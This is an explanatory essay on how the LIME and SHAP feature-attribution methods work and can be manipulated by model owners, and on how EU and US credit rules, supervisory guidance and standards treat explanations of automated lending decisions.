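# Risks of writing specific attribution methods into law when those methods can be manipulated

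## How LIME and SHAP explain a model's decision

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model, such as a credit score, by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. The two best known are LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017. Organisations present the results of these methods as evidence that a model is lawful or fair. Writing such a method into law is risky because experiments since 2019 have shown that a model's owner can influence the method's results.

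A bank uses a model to score loan applications and refuses one. The applicant wants to know what counted against her and whether she can fix or contest it. The bank's compliance officer has to make sure that the model does not rely on a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex that lenders cannot legally base decisions on. The model also should not rely on a proxy, a permitted input such as a postcode that carries much the same information. The regulator wants to know whether the bank's account of the refusal is true.

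A feature is an input that the model uses, such as income or length of employment. A credit model may combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the code, so the bank uses a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to be readable. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model does. In an audit, the compliance officer or the regulator examines whether the model meets a stated requirement. An auditor with black-box access can only submit records to the model and see its outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the code, parameters and data. LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP need only black-box access. They appeal to companies in good part because a company can explain a decision without disclosing the model.

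### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complex to describe as a whole may still behave simply for inputs close to a single case. For the refused applicant, LIME works as follows.

1. Make several thousand altered copies of her record, each with some values changed.
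2. Submit every copy to the model and note the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, larger the closer the copy is to her real record.
4. Fit a linear model, which is just a weighted sum of features, to those scores, so that it errs least on the copies with the largest weights.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, with $f$ for the bank's model, $x$ for the applicant's record and $g$ for a candidate linear model, LIME picks the $g$ that minimises

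$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

The sum runs over the altered copies $z$. Each term is the squared difference between the model's score and the linear model's score for that copy, multiplied by the closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. In practice, the user sets a limit on how many features the explanation may contain.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software handles data in tables, such as loan applications. The software divides the range of each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data. To make an altered copy, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from inside that bin. It then records a 1 for each feature where the copy falls into the applicant's own bin and a 0 where it does not, and fits the linear model to those ones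 and zeros rather than to the copy's actual values. The applicant therefore gets statements about ranges, such as that an income between two given figures lowered the score by a certain amount.

The weight of a copy is $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where $k$ is the number of features on which the copy and the applicant fall in different bins and $\nu$ is a width that the user can set. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. At that width the weighting is not very local, because a copy that matches the applicant on no feature still gets about 41% of the weight of a copy that matches her on every feature, however many columns there are.

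The user can also choose the number of copies (5,000 by default), the number of features to report (10 by default), how to cut the bins, how to measure distance, how to draw the copies, which kind of linear model to fit, and the random seed, which determines which copies the software draws. Different choices can produce different explanations of the same refusal.

### SHAP

SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his solution to models, with features as the players and the model's output as the proceeds. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning illustrates this with features that enter a room one at a time, in random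 order. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it enters, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Written out for a feature $i$ from the full set of features $F$, that is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $S$ is a set of features added before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before $i$.

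$v(S)$ is awkward to calculate because a credit model cannot run on an incomplete application. The software therefore fills in each missing feature with a value from the baseline, which is the reference case or population with which the explanation compares the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call the version with a single reference case Baseline Shapley. When the baseline is a group of people, the software averages the model's outputs over the group.

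SHAP's attributions therefore always add up to the model's output for this applicant minus its output for the baseline. Molnar gives the example of a flat that a model prices at €300,000, against an average of €310,000 for all flats. A nearby park adds €30,000, the floor area adds €10,000, the storey adds nothing and a ban on cats subtracts €50,000. These add up to −€10,000, the difference between the flat's predicted price and the average. LIME's coefficients are not guaranteed to add up in this way.

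A SHAP explanation shows why a model's score differs from a baseline, so whoever chooses the baseline decides which comparison is explained. *Do not explain without context* (2021) illustrates this with a single credit applicant and three baselines: all applicants, those who defaulted, and those who repaid. Each baseline produces different SHAP values for the same person and the same model. A refused applicant probably wants to know how she differs from people who got the loan, but a lender can defend either that comparison or one with the average of everyone who applied.

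### A calculation by hand

Suppose the bank's model has three yes/no features. A is 1 if the applicant belongs to a protected group. P is 1 if she lives in a certain district. In this town, everyone in the group lives there and nobody else does, so P is a perfect proxy for A. Z is 1 if she applied online, which is unrelated to A and P. The model's output is A, where 1 means refusal, so it refuses everyone in the group and accepts everyone else. The applicant's record, in the order A, P, Z, is (1,1,1), and the baseline is (0,0,0).

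To find the Shapley value of A, go through every set of features that could be in the room before A arrives.

| Already present | Record without A | Record with A | Change in output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0,0,0) | (1,0,0) | 1 | 1/3 |
| P | (0,1,0) | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1/6 |
| Z | (0,0,1) | (1,0,1) | 1 | 1/6 |
| P and Z | (0,1,1) | (1,1,1) | 1 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum for A is 1. The sums for P and Z are both 0, because switching either one on never changes the output. The attributions are therefore 1, 0 and 0, which add up to the difference between the applicant's output of 1 and the baseline's output of 0. SHAP correctly shows that this model discriminates only on A.

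LIME gives the same answer here. A linear model with a coefficient of 1 on A and 0 on the other two reproduces every output exactly, so LIME would choose it whatever the weights. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when a model is linear, LIME's default software for tables gives coefficients proportional to the model's own, and gives a feature that the model ignores a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. They also found that LIME produced artefacts that could mislead when a model divides the data into boxes, as decision trees do.

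### Shortcuts in the software

Three features make only eight possible records, which can all be checked, but twenty features make more than a million. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore works from a sample. According to the SHAP package's documentation, it evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features by default, or 2,088 times for a model with twenty features.

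Kernel SHAP then fits a regression much as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression produces exactly the Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and uses particular weights. These weights have little to do with how close a copy is to the applicant, and are largest for copies that keep nearly all of her values or nearly none, because the effect of a single feature is clearest in those copies. With twenty features, a copy that keeps one of her values has a weight of 0.05, compared with about one in a million for a copy that keeps ten.

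Two software defaults can mislead someone reading a report. Kernel SHAP now keeps only ten features by default, the same number as LIME, so a feature missing from the list may still have affected the decision. The numbers may also not be in the units the reader expects. For a yes/no model built with XGBoost, a widely used library, the SHAP documentation for tree-based models gives log-odds as the default scale, so an attribution of 0.4 does not mean forty percentage points.

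The applicant also cannot use a SHAP value to work out what to change. According to Molnar's chapter, it does not support a statement like "if I earned €300 more a year, my score would rise by five points". Statements of that kind come from counterfactual explanations, which search for a similar record that would have got a different decision.

### When features move together

The calculation above replaces absent features with baseline values, regardless of the values already present. Lundberg and Lee's own definition instead takes the average output over people who share the values already present, which statisticians call a conditional expectation. This average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated it by treating the features as unrelated, which again means filling in background values.

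The two approaches agree when features are unrelated and differ when they are related. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a removals firm whose hiring model uses only whether the candidate is male. In their invented data, every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the conditional version assigns 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting, although the model never uses the lifting score. Kernel SHAP assigns 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. In the bank's town, the conditional version would split the credit evenly between A and P. The compliance officer would then read that the model relies on the applicant's district as much as on her group. That is false as a description of the code, although the district does reveal the group.

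Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue on causal grounds that the unconditional version is the correct way to define dropping a feature, and that the SHAP package is right in practice where its stated theory is wrong. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the features are related, and the unconditional version runs the bank's model on records unlike any it was trained on.

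### Records that nobody submitted

To explain one refusal, the calculation in the table ran the model on all eight possible records, including the one the applicant submitted. Four of the others, those in which A and P differ, describe people who do not exist in this town, either group members who live outside the district or non-members who live in it. These four are unrealistic inputs, meaning altered records of a kind that real data do not contain.

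Any method that fills in absent features without regard to the present ones will produce unrealistic records. Merrick and Taly describe these records as composites, with some values from the applicant and the rest from a reference person. Molnar's chapter compares them to Frankenstein's monster. LIME has the same problem for a slightly different reason. It draws each feature separately, so, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out, its copies show no link between two features even if they are tightly linked in the bank's data. One partial exception is the SHAP package's mode for models made of decision trees, which needs no background data and instead uses counts of how many training cases went down each branch.

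For an ordinary bank model, unrealistic inputs are mostly a source of error. The training data included no such applicants, so the model's scores for them may be close to arbitrary. Unrealistic inputs also make it possible to distinguish an explanation method's queries from real applications. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) plotted LIME's altered records beside the real ones from a data set of criminal defendants and found the two visibly separated. They used this difference to build racially biased models with innocent-looking explanations.

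LIME's own quality check measures how well its linear model fits the scores of the altered copies. If the model being explained treats those copies differently from real applicants, a good fit is little evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour on real applicants.

### Who gains from the answer

"Why Should I Trust You?": Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier, which introduced LIME, pays little attention to these problems because it assumes a user who wants an accurate explanation. In one of its examples, a model sorts internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who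 learns this will fix the data, and has no reason to want a flattering explanation.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, everybody involved wants the system to work as well as possible. Their standard examples are debugging, scientific research, and a company developing a skin cancer detection tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, the parties have opposing interests, and the standard example is a refused loan. The bank computes the explanation and controls the model, the settings and usually the baseline. It knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it benefits from one that looks harmless. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of single decisions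 are pointless or even harmful in such settings.

The compliance officer's situation is cooperative while she is looking for faults before the model goes live, and LIME or SHAP charts may well help her find them. It becomes adversarial once the same charts go into a file for the regulator, because what the bank stands to gain from them has changed. Even without meaning to deceive, a bank can tilt the result by trying several reasonable settings and keeping the explanation it likes best.

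An explanation requirement in law mostly operates in adversarial settings, and it can take two forms. A property-based rule requires the bank to show that the model has a certain property, such as not using a protected characteristic, but leaves the technique open. The draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act that Bordt and colleagues examined was of this type. It required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output", but they observed that it did not specify what this meant technically. A method-naming rule specifies which technique the bank must or may use. A softer variant makes the named method a safe harbour, which means that using it counts as compliance but the bank may use another.

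A rule that requires "Shapley values" lets the bank choose among several sets of numbers unless it also specifies the baseline and how to treat absent features. Shapley values look like a natural candidate for a law that names a method to gain certainty, because they are the only way to divide a total that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Merrick and Taly mention researchers who speculated that no other method might satisfy the EU's data protection law. Sundararajan and Najmi dispute how much this uniqueness matters. The proof holds only once $v(S)$ is defined, and it can be defined in many ways that give very different results.

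## What laws, guidance and standards ask for today

None of the main EU provisions on explaining automated decisions names LIME, SHAP or any other technique. A bank's supervisor, auditors and consultants may still all expect SHAP charts, because a method can become expected or required in five ways, only some of which involve a legislature. The five ways differ mainly in what a company risks by using another method. The wordings in this table are invented.

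| How the method enters | Typical wording | If the company uses another method |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | "The lender shall calculate Shapley values" | It breaks the law |
| Safe harbour | "A lender that reports Shapley values complies" | It may still comply, but has to show how |
| Regulator's guidance | "Firms should consider tools such as Shapley values" | Its supervisor may ask why |
| Technical standard | A list of recognised methods | Usually nothing, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |
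| Industry habit | None | Examiners and clients may find its file unfamiliar |

The verb in a provision and the verb's object usually show how binding the provision is and whether it names a method. "Shall" and "must" create duties, "should" expresses an expectation, and "could" or "may" makes a suggestion. A rule is property-based if the object is a result, such as a clear explanation, and method-naming if the object is a technique. If "such as" comes before the technique, the technique is only an example.

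Whether a text is binding also depends on who issued it and in what form. A requirement in an EU regulation binds companies directly, but the same wording in a discussion paper has no legal force. An EU directive obliges each member state to pass a national law, so a lender has to read the national version, which may be more specific.

### Four European provisions

Four EU provisions matter most to the refused applicant and her bank: one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one in the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, and two in the AI Act of 2024. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness.

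| Provision | Trigger | Operative words | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of creditworthiness" | 20 November 2026 |
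| AI Act, Article 13 | A high-risk AI system | Transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of an Annex III system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful | "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements | Probably 2 August 2026 |

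All four are property-based, but they differ in who receives the explanation. Under Article 13 it goes to the deployer, so a software company that sells a model to a bank owes the information to the bank. The other three give the person affected by the decision a right to an explanation.

The word "solely" in the GDPR has let companies argue that the right does not apply, for instance because an employee signs off each refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited that argument in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The Consumer Credit Directive is easier for a refused borrower to use because the assessment need only "involve" automated processing, a difference that SmarterArticles says the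 legal scholar Łukasz Górski pointed out.

Article 18 of the European Union's Directive (EU) 2023/2225 (2023) entitles a credit applicant to an explanation that covers the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The applicant can also give the lender their own view and request a review. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay, including if it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Under Article 48 of the directive, member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass their national laws and had to apply them a year later. In France, *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée*, from the news site La Pause Info (2026), tells readers how to ask for an explanation and a human review.

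Article 18 also bars lenders from using the GDPR's special categories of data, which include ethnic origin and health, in the assessment, and from treating social networks as an external source. An auditor can check a ban on inputs by reading the list of inputs, without any attribution method. But a lender that uses a proxy, such as a postcode that reveals ethnic origin, would pass this check because the postcode is not itself in a special category.

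The European Union's Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later and postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems, including credit assessment, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the changes in the full text of the Act.

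It is harder to say when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended Article 113, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets 2 August 2026 as the general date, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. A lender could argue that no system is high-risk yet, because the rules defining high-risk systems are in the postponed sections. The dispute matters less for borrowers than for job applicants. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive now provides it for most consumer loans.

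### What the Court of Justice required of Dun & Bradstreet

The leading ruling on the GDPR wording is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but disclosed almost nothing else, claiming a trade secret.

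The case is a real example of an explanation that appears to contradict the decision. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK information, including a score, that showed her to have very good credit standing, yet the actual profiling had led to a refusal. The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the information was false.

The Vienna court asked an expert what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also included a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that CK could check the other information. The court then asked the Court of Justice whether EU law requires this much disclosure.

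The Court did not adopt the list. It held that CK is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step is enough. A company must give an explanation even if its model is complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how the actual profiling produced its result, if that result differed from the one it had reported to CK.

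"Actually applied" is in effect a requirement of faithfulness. A plausible, readable account of how a lender might have scored CK would not be enough if the lender had scored her differently. The Court also required intelligibility, which can conflict with faithfulness. Most people cannot use the formula, even though it is perfectly faithful. A bar chart with five features is easy to read but may leave out the feature that mattered.

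The Court gave one example of an explanation that might be sufficient, but did not prescribe a technique. It said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a SHAP chart does not provide. The ruling does not forbid a lender to send a SHAP chart, but a lender that sends only a chart cannot rely on the Court's example. Even a counterfactual explanation is not guaranteed to comply, because the Court left that decision to the national court.

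The Vienna court also asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can verify that the decision was based on it. Otherwise, it warned, any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice did not add that condition. CK can use her general right of access to check her personal data and obtain the credit profile, but the ruling does not give her a way to test the explanation against the model. If a company says the necessary material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

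According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let an applicant "understand and challenge" the decision. An applicant who has only one record, one refusal and one chart has little evidence for challenging an explanation that looks faithful. The data protection authority is better placed, because the GDPR entitles it to all the information it needs for its tasks. The ruling therefore legally requires the explanation to be true and leaves most of the checking to officials.

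### Guidance for banks and insurers

Financial supervisors have come closer than EU legislators to naming methods. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviews the supervisors' rules. It was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors around the world. The paper expresses its authors' views and is not binding.

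One review covered six documents from five countries on model risk management, which is the work of checking, documenting and monitoring the models a bank relies on. Only a couple mention explainability outright. The others imply it through duties to record a model's assumptions, have independent staff validate the model, and make sure senior managers understand it well enough to question it.

The duties that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe are mostly about results:

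- Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, expected validators to make sure that the people concerned can understand the model. This was in a draft of November 2023, which OSFI has since finalised.
- The central bank of the United Arab Emirates does not let a bank treat a bought-in model as fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it.
- Japan's Financial Services Agency is more lenient about bought-in models, and accepts that a bank may have to validate them on the best information available.
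- The Monetary Authority of Singapore wants people to have a way to inquire about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review.
- Switzerland's FINMA looked harder at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors or supervisors. It examined what drove the results and how the application behaved under different conditions.

A bank could meet any of these with or without SHAP, but a paper for insurance supervisors names specific methods. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards for insurance supervision, published the paper on AI in July 2025. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, it suggests that the use of complex AI systems could be conditional on "explainability tools such as Shapley values or LIME", with recognition of the tools' limitations. It also suggests that insurers consider a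 simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are limited.

This sentence makes a suggestion and gives two examples. But a national supervisor could turn it into a binding rule by changing "could" to "must" and dropping "such as". An insurer would then comply just by running Shapley values or LIME, whatever the results showed and however faithful they were to the model. It could therefore comply even with a model built to manipulate the tool's results.

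The same association gives an example of what an insurer might tell a customer based on SHAP: driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The statement is clear, but it leaves out most of what a SHAP explanation depends on. It omits the baseline, so she does not know whether the insurer compared her with all drivers or with good ones. It also omits whether each factor raised or lowered her premium.

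Converting attributions to percentages loses their signs, as the flat in the previous section shows. Its attributions were €30,000 for the park, €10,000 for the floor area and −€50,000 for the ban on cats. To express these as percentages, one has to drop the signs and divide each amount by their total, €90,000. The park then has a 33% impact, the floor area 11% and the ban 56%. A seller who reads only the percentages could not tell that the park helped and the ban hurt.

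Pérez-Cruz and colleagues name SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations as the methods for models that nobody can read directly. They acknowledge weaknesses, including that explanations can fail to match the model's actual decision or change drastically after a small change in the input, and that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. They also cite research showing that a misleading explanation can look plausible, and Bordt and colleagues' argument that these methods fail when the parties have opposing interests.

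They nevertheless suggest that guidelines could require banks to use explanation techniques for black-box models. They add that supervisors may need to require "a suite of methods", because a single method may not reveal enough about a complex model. Using a suite is sensible for a bank looking for its own mistakes, but it gives less protection against a bank that has something to hide. LIME and Kernel SHAP both query the model with unrealistic inputs, the weakness that Slack and colleagues exploited, so a suite of these two is not much harder to fool than either alone.

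In a footnote to an otherwise careful paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues misdescribe LIME. They write that it gives higher weights to risk factors whose outputs are more similar to the original input, but LIME weights altered records, not risk factors. The error is harmless in a footnote, but in a binding definition it would require lenders to run something other than LIME.

Another of their proposals would reduce the demand for explanations. Supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if it performs clearly better than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the outputs stay consistent, human oversight, and an automatic stop for extreme situations. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict their use to certain risks or set a stricter minimum on the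 result. A bank approved this way would have less reason to produce a chart just to reassure supervisors.

### Technical standards

Standards are voluntary, but the AI Act gives some of them legal force. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. According to Danish Standards, the high-risk duties were postponed partly so that companies would have the standards and guidelines before the duties begin.

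The wording of those standards could therefore decide whether Article 13 remains property-based in practice. If a harmonised standard accepted a SHAP chart as enough for a deployer to interpret an output, providers would have a strong legal reason to supply one, even where another method suited the model better. The rules would then favour SHAP without Parliament and Council having voted on that choice.

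The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have already published a technical specification on explanation methods, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Following it does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. It offers "a non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that organisations can use to comply with regulatory requirements. The approaches include post-hoc methods for single decisions and for whole models, models that people can read directly, and tests such as removing a component to see what changes. Because the list is non-exhaustive, a company may use a method that is not on it. A law that required "a method described in TS 6254" would remove that freedom and admit every method on the list, including unsuitable ones.

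In ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025, an explanation can express either a "rationale" or a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, without any assumption about which causes affected it.

A rationale and a justification can differ greatly. In the bank's town from the previous section, the model uses only group membership, and the district is a perfect proxy for it. "We refused you because you belong to the group" is a rationale, while "We refused you because you live in the district" is a justification, since knowing the district is enough to arrive at the refusal. The draft counts both as explanations.

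The second statement would do well on the draft's measure of "behavioural accuracy", which compares the outcomes that an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions, because the district correctly predicts every real decision in this town. The statement is still false about the model, and it would not meet the Court's standard, because the district played no part in the procedure "actually applied". A drafter using the terms of the ISO/IEC draft should therefore require a rationale, since the bank's answer about the district would satisfy a clause that requires only an "explanation".

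The draft also has an annex on concerns and limitations, with headings on human biases (such as over-interpretation), excessively persuasive explanations, security and privacy, and how explanations reach their audience. No heading specifically addresses a company altering its model or settings to get a better-looking explanation. The closest is the one on excessively persuasive explanations, but an explanation can be too persuasive without anyone having tampered with it.

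### How SHAP becomes the expected answer

Some binding rules outside the EU prescribe a technique. The US credit rules describe two methods for choosing which reasons a lender gives for refusing credit, and New York City's hiring law prescribes a calculation for detecting bias. Neither requires LIME or SHAP. The pressure to use them comes from guidance and standards, and above all from what other companies do.

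Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods in a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Feature importance is a general name for measures of how much each feature matters to a model. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, because other companies had supplied them. This probably favours SHAP, since a bank that cannot look inside a model it bought needs a method that works by queries alone, and free software for Kernel SHAP is easy to find.

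Common practice can then become guidance without anyone deciding that it should. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend that guidelines on model risk "reflect industry practices" and adapt as these evolve. This is a reasonable way to keep rules practical, but supervisors learn about industry practice from surveys like the British one. If most firms report using SHAP, a guideline that follows practice will mention it, giving firms that use other methods a reason to switch, and the next survey will then show even more firms using SHAP.

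No step in this process requires anyone to test whether SHAP reveals what a model's owner wants to hide. Its popularity is not evidence either way, because firms may have adopted it to debug their models or because a supervisor had accepted it from someone else.

Legal researchers have begun to question whether technical explanations fulfil the duties companies use them to meet. SmarterArticles reports on a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber, which finds that the academic literature meant to connect law and explanation methods mostly fails to do so. SmarterArticles also reports an argument, apparently Górski's, that technical explanations amount to a "regulatory fiction". That phrase seems too strong for a lender that uses SHAP honestly, chooses a sensible baseline and states what would have changed the result, but it fits better when a lender produces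 a SHAP chart only because an examiner expects one.

A compliance officer in the EU who is told that "the regulator requires SHAP" should ask which provision says so. The four provisions above require that an explanation be meaningful, clear or comprehensible, or that an output be interpretable. If the source is a supervisor's paper, it probably names the method only as an example, and she is free to propose a better one.

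## The two methods named in the US credit rules

Since the 1980s, long before LIME and SHAP existed, the official guidance on US credit rules has described two methods for choosing the reasons for a refusal. For a simple scorecard, both methods compute Shapley values. They differ only in the baseline, so they can give the same applicant different reasons for the same refusal.

The rules are in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took it over in 2011 with few changes, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

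A lender that refuses an applicant must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender uses a scorecard, it awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Every factor on which the applicant got less than the maximum helped to keep her below the pass mark, so the lender needs a way to decide which were the main ones.

The Federal Reserve Board addressed attribution methods in a 1982 interpretation, which took effect in April 1983. Creditors wanted to choose their own method, but consumer commenters feared that flexibility would mask discrimination. The Board gave creditors most of what they wanted. It described two methods but required neither, and it accepted any other method with "substantially similar" results.

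In 1985 the Board proposed an official staff commentary that would incorporate its existing interpretations (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 1985), and it adopted the commentary that November. The passage on methods remains in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Under the first method, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The second method uses the average for all applicants instead. The lender may calculate the averages while developing the scorecard or while using it.

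### The duty to give the actual reasons

The same commentary contains a property-based rule, which requires the lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car (the commentary's example), even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

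Other comments apply this to particular cases. If one negative factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that factor. If an applicant passes the scorecard but an employee refuses her after reviewing her record, the reasons must come from that review. A lender also cannot just pass on the key factors behind a credit score it obtained from someone else.

The commentary requires less detail than the Court of Justice required of Dun & Bradstreet. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". It also does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

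The commentary therefore requires creditors to give true reasons and provides a safe harbour for two methods of finding them. This works only if the two methods reliably find the true reasons. For a scorecard, whether they do depends on what "principal" means.

### One refusal with two different main reasons

An invented scorecard has a pass mark of 200 and four factors: payment history, utilisation, employment and income. Applicants earn more points for paying on time and for using a smaller share of their credit limits (utilisation). One applicant scores 160, so the lender refuses her.

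| Factor | Applicant's points | Near-pass average | Points short | All-applicant average | Points short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 70 | 15 | 85 | 30 |
| Utilisation | 40 | 60 | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Employment | 35 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 220 | 60 |

The first method gives utilisation as the main reason, where she is 20 points short, and the second gives payment history, where she is 30 points short. Both answers are lawful and arithmetically correct. The people who only just passed in this example tend to have mediocre payment histories offset by low card balances, so her balances are high compared with theirs. Among applicants in general, her balances are ordinary and her payment history is poor.

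To see why these are Shapley values, write the scorecard as a sum, with $g_i(x_i)$ for the points that the applicant gets on factor $i$ and $\bar g_i$ for the baseline group's average points on it. Before a factor enters the calculation, it contributes $\bar g_i$ to the total. Once it enters, it contributes $g_i(x_i)$. The other factors' points do not change, so the effect is the same in every order, and the average over all orders is simply

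$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i.$$

For utilisation, this is 40 − 60 = −20 with the near-pass baseline and 40 − 45 = −5 with the all-applicant baseline. The four values add up to −42 in the first case and −60 in the second, which are the differences between her total and each group's average total. This calculation applies to the unconditional version of SHAP. The conditional version would generally give different numbers if the factors are related.

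Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked in the model risk department of the bank Wells Fargo, reach the same result in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) when the baseline is a single accepted applicant. For a linear model without interactions, each factor's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the refused and accepted applicants' values for that factor.

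The commentary is more precise than a rule that only requires "Shapley values", because it names the baselines. A lender could not easily defend using another baseline, such as applicants who later defaulted, unless the results resembled those of one of the two named methods. But similar results to either method are enough, and in the example the two methods give different main reasons.

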